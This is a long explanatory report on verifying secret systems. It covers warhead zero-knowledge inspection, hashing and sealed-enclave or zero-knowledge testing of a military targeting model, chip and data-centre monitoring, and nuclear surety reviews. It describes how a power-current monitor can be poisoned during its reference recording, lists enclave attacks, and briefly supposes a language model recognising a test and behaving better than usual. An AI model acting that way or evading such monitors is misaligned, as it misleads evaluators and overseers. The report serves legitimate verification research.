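A machine fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Some parts of the warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of its insides. The detectors are tubes of gel containing superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The tubes need no electronics, and the host can put bubbles in them before the inspection by exposing them to neutrons.

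Suppose the two sides agree that one detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles, the number it would collect with nothing in the beam. The host knows that the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 3,200, so he secretly preloads the detector with 1,800. If the inspected object is genuine, the inspector counts about 5,000. She knew this number beforehand, so she learns nothing about the design from the count.

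The count varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about √5,000, or 71. An object that adds only 2,900 brings the total to 4,700, which is 300 too few. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large, more than four standard deviations, only about once in 100,000 measurements.

The random variation must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host always preloaded exactly 1,800 bubbles, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, and repeated totals would have a standard deviation of about 57 instead of 71. With enough repeated measurements, an inspector could square 57 and learn roughly how many neutrons the warhead let through. The preload therefore has to vary randomly in the same way as the measurement.

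A dishonest host could still try to match the preload to a fake by putting 2,100 bubbles in a detector meant for an object that adds 2,900. The host therefore has to offer the inspector two preloaded sets of detectors, and she chooses at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection.

| Secret preload | Total on the reference warhead, which adds 3,200 | Total on the fake, which adds 2,900 |
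|---|---|---|
| 1,800, prepared for the real warhead | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| 2,100, prepared for the fake | 5,300 | 5,000 |

If the host prepares one set of each kind, both totals come to 5,000 only when the inspector happens to match them as the host hoped. The chance of this is 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 32 for five rounds in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The host could instead preload both sets with 1,950, making each total wrong by 150. An error of about two standard deviations might pass as chance once, but over four repetitions the average would be more than four standard deviations off.

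A real inspection would use many detectors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes a simulation in which the host replaced tungsten rings in a test object with lead ones. With an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles per detector, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the swap more than 99% of the time. The test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects, which the inspectors would then measure again.

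### Laboratory tests and remaining problems

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on stacks of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. The test used seven detectors and combined ten exposures to get an agreed total of 1,191. The matching stack gave totals consistent with chance. Three altered stacks were obviously different, including one with a single steel cube missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one gave a less clear result, because a matching stack would differ by that much about 1.3% of the time. A treaty would have to specify whether that counts as a failure.

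They also calculated that a cheating host who presents a larger batch, with nine fakes and one reference warhead, escapes detection 19% of the time in one round if each mismatched test has a 10% chance of missing the difference.

Other methods use neutrons of particular energies, which can reveal what an object is made of. Each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so an isotope shows up as dips in the count at particular arrival times. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a system that protects the design with an encrypting filter, a layer of material that stays in the beam for both the reference and the inspected object. The inspector can compare the two results but can't separate the warhead's effect from the filter's, because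 she doesn't know what the filter is made of.

Kowitt and colleagues added an information barrier made from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to check one by one. It counts neutrons only in agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through just 15 of the parts, so the host knows where to look for a leak. In their test, highly enriched uranium stood in for the warhead and depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio of counts in two windows was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

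The result is promising, but the objects tested were thin plates. The researchers have not yet used this equipment to test plutonium, or a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong shape. Their neutron generator's output was also unstable, so the result comes from the two days when it was stable. They have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the power supply.

In 2014 a panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the original zero-knowledge proposal and found more basic problems. A failed measurement can leak secrets even if the host is honest, according to Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015). For instance, if the neutron machine never switched on, the inspector would find 1,800 bubbles and could subtract them from 5,000 to get the secret count. An object placed slightly out of line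 would reveal the edges of its parts. Shuffling the detectors before counting would hide where any differences were, but other information might still leak.

The panel also pointed out that matching objects could all be empty containers. The method therefore depends on a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* belongs to a line of work in which inspectors take this reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to arm them with dummies. It might plant one dummy for inspectors to find, but it would struggle more to fool inspectors who took several warheads from a large missile field.

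### Why a model is different

Suppose a cleared team has tested Gannet, and the Air Force says that all 200 of its drone units use the tested version. Comparing two models is much easier than comparing two warheads. A program can turn Gannet's weights into a short string called a hash, and changing a single weight will almost certainly produce a different string. An inspector could compare hashes without seeing the weights, and the result would have no random error.

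Random selection also helps the inspector here. The Air Force might show her an approved copy while 20 of the units use another version. If she picked 20 units at random and checked their hashes, she would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong copy. She would still need evidence that each hash came from the model the computer was actually running, which secure enclaves could provide.

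But matching hashes don't show that Gannet works. A warhead is a weapon because of the amount, type and arrangement of its material, which neutrons can measure. Nobody can read Gannet's weights this way, so two identical copies could share an unnoticed mistake.

There is also no trusted template of a safe model. A warhead's presence on a deployed missile is good evidence that it is real, but finding Gannet in a drone unit shows only that the Air Force uses it. The best available reference is a version that someone has tested, and a model that matches it would share any faults that the test missed.

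A warhead's radiation signature also stays fairly stable, and two governments can agree to tolerate small manufacturing differences. Gannet's hash changes completely every time the contractor retrains it, even if the new version behaves almost identically. The inspector would know that Gannet had changed but not whether the change mattered. If someone gave a new instruction to the version that runs on a language model, she might not notice any change, because the weights would still match.

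Any agreement to give up a model is also hard to verify because models can be copied. Once inspectors have watched workers dismantle a warhead, that warhead no longer exists, but the Air Force could delete Gannet in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a laboratory that helps develop warhead inspection methods, also cite the argument that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. In their view, AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and interpretability research is not yet conclusive enough to provide one.

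The NSA's cyber benchmark is more like an attribute test, because it checks whether a model passes a threshold. The NSA keeps its threshold secret, but an arms inspector can't, since both governments have to agree on the threshold for an inspection beforehand.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

Some researchers would avoid many of these problems by inspecting the hardware. Inspectors can count AI chips, and the largest training runs need thousands of them. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking how countries use these chips would be no harder than the nuclear inspections those countries already accepted. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing private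 data, and starting with a limited system that governments could expand later. Baker accepts that governments would probably tolerate less expense and disruption for AI than for nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's earlier nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they failed to find undeclared facilities. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A country could similarly declare some of its data centres and hide others.

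*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that both sides monitor the entrances to known sites, as they did at some missile factories, so that nobody can secretly remove chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining checks built into chips, equipment outside the chips, and information from staff. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter and would require chips to stay switched off wherever inspectors could not verify their use.

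Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did only work its operator had declared. A program learned the normal pattern from these recordings and flagged any departure from it. It detected all 188 periods of hidden training mixed in with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

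The method depends on an honest reference recording, which Kimpson compares to the template in warhead inspection. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no alarm on the declared work, so inspectors would have no sign that it had failed. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small language model, and the operator did not adapt its tricks to the monitor.

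Inspectors could also monitor the data that enter and leave a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record hashes of all this traffic without either side having to trust a processor that the other controls. The operator would keep the original data, and inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. The design deals with certification by splitting the light in the optical fibre, so that the operator can see that only hashes reach the inspectors.

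These methods suit agreements about large training runs better than audits of particular military tools. A government could train an image model like Gannet on far fewer chips than a leading language model needs, and a complete record of those chips would not show how often the model misses a launcher. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the declared work complies with an agreement.

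A cleared evaluator could still use monitoring to learn when her findings had gone out of date. If the Air Force retrained Gannet on the servers that run it, an electrical current sensor might detect the training. If the contractor retrained it elsewhere and sent the new weights over the network, the traffic record would include the file. Somebody could also carry the weights in on a drive, so the Air Force would still need guards at the door.

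## Testing a secret model through secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Someone has to test Gannet to find out how often it misses a launcher, because matching hashes, or fingerprints, can't show that. Normally, either the evaluator sees the model or the Air Force sees the test. Computer scientists have developed two ways to avoid this. A secure enclave can run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. A zero-knowledge proof lets the model's owner show that a score is correct without revealing the weights.

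The evaluator needs secrecy as much as the Air Force does, because a contractor that saw her pictures could train Gannet on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this shared need "mutual privacy". Commercial evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own computers and rely on a contract or a promise that the developer won't keep them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that such promises can fail by accident, and cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

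### How a sealed test works

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate for each chip so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes, producing a report called an attestation.

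A sealed test of Gannet could go like this:

1. The Air Force gives the evaluator a hash of Gannet's weights. This is called a commitment, because the Air Force can't substitute other weights later without her noticing.
2. Both sides read the test program and agree on what it will release, for example the number of launchers missed and the number of other vehicles flagged.
3. The Air Force starts the program in an enclave. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number, and the attestation has to include it, so nobody can replay an old one. She builds the program from its source code herself and checks that her hash matches the one in the attestation.
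4. She encrypts her pictures so that only this enclave can open them. The Air Force does the same with the weights.
5. The enclave decrypts both, checks the weights against the commitment and runs the test.
6. It releases the two agreed numbers, with a signed statement that links them to the hashes of the model, the program and the pictures. Then it erases everything and shuts down.

The second step is difficult if the contractor's code is also secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that the contractor black out the sensitive parts. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding and multiplying, which cannot send data out of the enclave.

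### Three trials

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. Amazon's enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models, so the researchers compressed the weights to fit an ordinary processor.

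| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, but running without a GPU was much more expensive. With 500 questions, the difference between 51.4% and 52.6% could easily be chance. The uncompressed model did better, partly because compression had reduced accuracy somewhat. The enclave therefore certified the score of a slightly worse model than the one people would normally use.

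OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, had already tried an enclave with a GPU in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

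OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had a real secret to protect in that pilot. In August 2026 Google announced a trial with real secrets. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts. The model ran on a single GPU in Google's cloud.

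*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, says that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical paper qualifies this claim. The engineers could not rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts, so nobody outside Google could check all the code. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement.

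Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave should be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's maker collude. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing. If the Air Force ran the building, the computers and the verification service, Gannet's evaluator would be in the same position.

The paper gives no scores. Its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from an earlier Nvidia article, not from this trial. The trial's main achievement was therefore getting two organisations to trust an enclave with secrets they cared about.

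### Turning a model into equations

An evaluator who doesn't trust the chip's maker could ask for a zero-knowledge proof instead. It would prove only that the model with a particular cryptographic commitment produces a particular output from a particular input.

The prover, here the Air Force, first converts the model to whole numbers, because the proof needs exact arithmetic. Suppose one of Gannet's neurons has the weights 3, −2, 1 and 4 and receives the inputs 5, 4, 2 and 1. Its total is 15 − 8 + 2 + 4 = 13, and the equation for that total is one of the constraints the proof must satisfy. Some steps, such as setting negative totals to zero, are awkward to write as equations, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

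Checking every multiplication would mean redoing the whole computation with the secret weights in view. A method called sumcheck avoids this. Split the weights into a first half (3, −2) and a second half (1, 4), and draw a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. The lines are 3 − 2X and −2 + 6X, where X = 0 gives the first half and X = 1 the second. The inputs become 5 − 3X and 4 − 3X in the same way. Multiplying and adding gives

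g(X) = (3 − 2X)(5 − 3X) + (−2 + 6X)(4 − 3X) = 7 + 11X − 12X².

The prover sends g, and the evaluator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 6 = 13. She then picks a random X, say 10, and the prover must show that the two products at X = 10 add up to g(10), which is −1,083. This round reduces the four products to two, and another reduces them to one, which she can check against the commitments.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 14 would have to send a false g. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so if the evaluator picks X from a very large set of numbers, the false g will almost certainly give the wrong value at X. The prover would then have to defend another false claim in the next round. Each round halves the list, so a sum of about a million products takes 20 rounds.

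Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 17, 3 and 20 are equal, and a dishonest prover could exploit that. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion and adds checks that no value is large enough to wrap around.

### What proofs cost

Proofs take a lot of computing resources because the prover must account for every number the model computes. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of extra training for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, although a single GPU can do it one layer at a time.

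*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system that could prove how a model had been trained as well as what it did. The owner publishes hashes of the training data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then answers an auditor's questions about both. The method reveals the model's architecture and can't detect whether somebody tampered with the data beforehand. *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports that proving a single training step took 328 seconds for an image model with 3.5 million weights. If retraining Gannet took 10,000 such steps, the proof would take 38 days, longer than the month between versions.

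Proving only what a finished model does takes much less computation. The table gives times from Xia and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Solberg, each on one GPU. The GPUs differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Weights in the model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
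| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLMPoT figure is the sum of separate measurements of the operations, made on artificial data. FlashProve normally confirms only the single token after each sequence, which would be enough for a model that answers yes or no.

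Progress has been fast. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) still called these proofs impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove the whole sequence at once. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 test prompts of that length would cost about $640 and take one GPU about 11 days.

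Sable would not suit a secret model, however, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, and this test alone would require half that many. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that takes a few milliseconds but must reveal some of the model's weights to the checker.

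The proof also covers only the whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of one 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, although two other models' scores on standard tests stayed within two percentage points of the originals' scores. For the proof to apply to the model used in the field, the Air Force would need to use the whole-number version of Gannet there.

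The most important limit for an evaluator is that the model's owner has to see the test, since the owner runs the model to produce the proof. Liang and colleagues have the owner commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test. This stops the owner from adjusting the model to the questions, but the auditor can't safely reuse them on the next version. A sealed test in an enclave avoids this problem.

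### What a certified score leaves open

If the enclave certifies that the model with a certain fingerprint missed 2 of 100 launchers, the evaluator can be fairly sure of that count. But the certificate would look the same if none of her pictures showed snow, or if a language-model version of Gannet had recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

The fingerprint of the test does help a later reviewer, because nobody could secretly replace an easy test with a harder one afterward. An inspector general with the right clearance could ask for the pictures, confirm that they match the fingerprint, and judge whether they resemble the places where Gannet flies. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand.

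Anyone who uses an enclave must also trust the hardware. If the maker's signing keys leaked, or a government forced the maker to misuse them, someone could sign a false attestation. An American inspector general might accept that risk with an American chip, but a Russian or Chinese arms inspector probably would not, for the same reasons warhead inspectors distrust equipment the host has kept.

Attackers can also break enclaves without the chipmaker's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks published between 2021 and 2025 that exploited patterns in encrypted memory, sent the processor malicious interrupts, or made two memory addresses point to the same location. An evaluator can refuse a chip whose software lacks the latest fixes, but a fix can't recover weights already copied. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false score less likely, but it would also give an attacker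 more chances to steal the weights, because breaking one enclave would be enough.

### Checking the model in use

The certificate doesn't show that the Air Force uses the tested version of Gannet. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave that serves users look up the audit in a log, hash the model it has been given, and run the model only if its hash matches the one in the audit. For Gannet, each of the 200 drone units would need a computer with a suitable chip. An inspector could then send any unit a random number and get back a signed report of what it was running.

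The fingerprint would have to cover more than the weights. If it left out the score that triggers a flag, a unit could halve that score and still pass. If the system used a language model, the fingerprint should also cover the model's written instructions. It could not usefully cover a target database that changes every day, so it would not have revealed an out-of-date entry like the one in the Minab case.

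Every retraining changes the fingerprint, so all 200 units would not run the new version until someone had tested it. Each month the contractor would have to commit to the new weights, run the sealed test again and add the result to the log. This could be quick, because both sides would already have approved the test program. The Air Force might still need an override for emergencies, and the log should record each use.

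The log should record failed tests too. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions of Gannet, each of which would find 90% of launchers in the long run. On a test with 100 launchers, the best of the 20 would probably find about 95 by luck. If the log recorded only that result, Gannet would seem to have improved. Sealing the test doesn't prevent this selection, so the evaluator should still replace some of her pictures each month.

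Auditors could use zero-knowledge proofs to check individual decisions after the fact. In *NanoZK* (2026), the checker first confirms that the proof's commitment matches the announced model. An inspector general could pick 50 of last month's flags at random and require a proof that the approved version produced each score, if the Air Force had kept the pictures. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise finds that full proofs suit on-demand audits, while enclaves suit settings where people trust the hardware.

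### Each answer reveals something

A sealed test protects the model only if the evaluator gets few answers. If she runs 200 pictures and then 199 of the same pictures, she can tell from the change in the number of flags whether Gannet flagged the picture she removed. With enough of these runs, she could learn which vehicles Gannet misses, the information the Air Force classified. The two sides could limit the number of runs, round the results or release only a pass or fail.

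These limits would prevent the open-ended questioning that the auditors in *AuditBench* relied on, where each question depends on the last answer. Approval would also take too long. If every new question took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, 100 questions would take almost 47 hours.

An AI auditor inside the enclave could ask the model any number of questions and release only a short report. But the Air Force would have to make sure the report contained no secrets, and the evaluator couldn't read the conversation to check whether the auditor had interpreted its findings correctly. A sealed test therefore works well for measuring a known weakness repeatedly but poorly for finding a new one.

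### Classified networks

All three enclave trials ran on commercial clouds, and their published accounts don't mention classified data. A government that had tried the method on a secret network might not announce it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

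A classified network would complicate the attestation. The 2024 pilot relied on verification services run by Microsoft and Nvidia, which couldn't be reached from a network cut off from the internet. Anyone can run such a service, but the evaluator has to trust whoever does, so an inspector general's office would be a better choice than the Air Force. Security officials might also object to encrypted files they are not allowed to open.

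The NSA's cyber benchmark may be a better first use than Gannet. The NSA wants to hide its tasks from AI companies, and the companies want to keep their weights secret. An enclave could protect both, and Isaac and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests and government evaluators. But the models that most need testing are too big for the equipment used so far. Google's trial used one GPU, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of the same kind. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many GPUs as their next step. Using more GPUs adds a new risk, because the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model.

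## Nuclear surety reviews

A sealed test might certify that Gannet missed 2 launchers out of 100, but the people responsible for American nuclear weapons have to defend far smaller numbers. A bomb in normal storage and use must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by accident during its lifetime, and nobody could test enough bombs to measure that. Engineers instead design the weapon so that they can argue for the figure from its parts, and cleared reviewers check the argument. Nuclear surety is the set of rules, reviews and inspections that keep the weapons safe, secure and under control.

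### Four standards and a review group

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. The military must have measures that prevent:

1. a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear explosion
2. anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a valid order
3. anyone or anything from doing so inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones such as a fire
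4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or launch of a weapon.

The fourth standard used to require only adequate security. The digital part dates from December 2024, and the older detailed rules stay in force until officials revise them.

A panel called a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group (formerly Safety Group) judges whether a weapon system meets the standards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes how it works. The service responsible for the system, such as the Air Force, convenes the group and chooses its chair. The members come from the military services, Strategic Command (which would carry out a nuclear strike), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and usually the Energy Department, which designs the warheads. Members are normally lieutenant colonels or above, or civilians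 of equal rank, with long experience of nuclear weapons. No member may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system under review.

A group first studies a system while engineers can still change the design cheaply, again before it enters service, a third time by its second year of use, and then at least once every five years. An accident, a modification or a change in how crews use the weapon can prompt a special study. The members receive technical descriptions 30 days beforehand, read reports of past accidents and watch crews at work, usually with training weapons. Need-to-know rules apply within the group too, so the chair may learn about specific security weaknesses that most members may not, and those findings stay out of the main list.

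Every member signs the report, and dissenters can attach their own opinions. The service can't change the report afterwards, but it can reject a finding if it gives reasons. It must choose a corrective action for each recommendation it accepts, and every July it reports any unfinished actions to an assistant secretary of defense. The Department of Energy can take an unresolved dispute to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which it shares with the Department of Defense (Department of Energy, 2009).

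The group also drafts safety rules for the system, which an under secretary of defense must approve. Until those rules are in force, the military can't accept custody of the weapon or operate it. Neither an inspector general nor the Pentagon's test office has such direct control over a system's use. But the group can't order the service to do anything. If a system fails a standard, the group may draft rules that let crews keep using it with a known vulnerability.

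### How engineers argue for one in a billion

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set the numerical limits in 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them, and the Pentagon's manual still uses them.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and use, before launch or the signal that starts arming | 1 in 1,000,000,000 over the weapon's lifetime |
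| An accident, such as a crash or fire, before that point | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident |
| The high explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 for a yield above four pounds of TNT |

The first two limits cover faults in the weapon's own parts. They don't cover a crew that sends the correct signals without permission, which the second standard addresses.

The accident record can't establish figures this small. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons and Related Nuclear Test*, a 1990 reply to a congressional committee chairman, called the nuclear safety record perfect because no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if each accident had a 9% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 32 did. Some of the weapons also had no nuclear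 core installed at the time.

The record understates how close one of the accidents came to a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding.

Sandia National Laboratories lists three principles that modern nuclear weapon designs rely on: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means putting the parts that could cause a detonation behind a barrier, so that stray electricity from a short circuit or lightning can't reach them. The barrier needs an opening, because the weapon has to work when the President orders its use. Two switches called strong links close that opening.

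Incompatibility means that a strong link responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One of the two strong links responds to a coded pattern that depends on a human decision. The other responds to evidence of the right kind of flight, such as the spin or trajectory of a falling bomb. If the coded pattern consisted of 24 pulses, each long or short, there would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible patterns, so a random one would match about once in 17 million tries. Strong links are physical mechanisms, small enough that workers sometimes assemble them with a microscope and tweezers, according to Sandia Lab News (2013).

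Inoperability covers fires hot enough to destroy the strong links. The weapon can't detonate without a part called a weak link, which engineers design to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links and the barrier, so the weapon should be inoperable before the barrier fails.

Suppose each of a bomb's two strong links wrongly lets electricity through in one crash in 1,000. If the causes are independent, both fail in one crash in a million. Engineers can support each one-in-1,000 claim with a few thousand tests and an understanding of the materials, so they don't need to run a million crash tests.

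The weak point is the assumption that the links fail independently. If one crash in 10,000 crushes both links, the chance that both fail in a crash is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Brewer, a Sandia engineer, therefore emphasises layers of protection whose failures have independent causes. A reviewer can examine whether the causes are independent by asking where the links sit, what they are made of, and what could break both. Sandia gives its assessors separate funding and managers so that the designers don't control them.

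### Checking the software

Computers now carry some of the signals that arm and launch nuclear weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) reserves its most demanding review, called a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, for software that can start, alter or validate such a signal.

The reviewers must work for a different company or government organisation than the developers, with separate management and funding. They write their own tests, obtain their own tools and look for sabotage as well as mistakes. They must not tell the developers how they test, and their fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault. Gannet's testers would need similar secrecy. A former reviewer can't join the development team for at least three years. The results go directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which approves the reviewers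 and certifies the software. At the end, the reviewers rebuild the program from its source code and compare it, bit for bit, with the version the developers delivered.

The Air Force also restricts how developers write the software, so that reviewers can realistically understand it. The source code must be readable and contain no unused code. The program may not change its own instructions, and it must use the same memory layout each time it runs. The final signal to launch or release a weapon requires two distinct human actions, but one action can cancel an earlier signal. After a serious fault, the program must return to a safe state.

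Some of the rules guard against a single stray electrical error. If a computer stored "safe" as 0 and "armed" as 1, one flipped bit would arm the weapon. Developers must use patterns that stay distinct even if two bits flip. For example, 01101001 for "safe" and 10010100 for "armed" differ in seven of their eight bits. The software also must not contain the coded pattern for the strong link in a usable form. It assembles the pattern only after an operator acts, so a software fault is less likely to send it.

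The Air Force certifies each release of this software as a whole and doesn't allow developers to send frequent small updates straight to operational units. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts met for three days in 2025 to rewrite the manual. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the Air Force Materiel Command expected publication later that year, but the August 2022 revision was still the posted edition in July 2026.

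### The Drell panel

In the spring of 1990 it became public that the nuclear weapons laboratories wanted the Air Force to stop loading SRAM-A missiles onto bombers on runway alert. They also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, for an independent review. An extract from their report appeared as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990).

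The three panel members received formal briefings and wrote a classified section on individual weapons. They were outsiders to the current programme but not to the field, since Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. The panel pointed out that knowledge of nuclear weapons was concentrated in a few laboratories and contractors.

Its most important finding was that officials had known about serious problems for at least a decade without fixing them. An earlier presidential task group had complained that the government identified in 1973 ways to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The Energy Department's top job for nuclear weapons had been vacant or filled by a temporary official for more than three years.

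The panel also thought the existing safety groups had a conflict of interest. The service that wanted the weapon always chaired the group, and most members usually reported to that service, so their careers could depend on the service. The panel recommended separate "red teams" that would look for dangers the designers had missed and could report directly to the two cabinet secretaries. In a dispute, it wanted the designers to have to prove that the weapon was safe. The current manual bars a system's designers and developers from the group that reviews it, but the service still chooses the chair.

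The panel's harshest questions were about the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. It used conventional high explosive, which is more likely than the newer insensitive explosive to go off in a crash or fire. The warhead also sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a safer warhead would have been heavier or less powerful. The panel asked for a national review of whether to redesign the W88.

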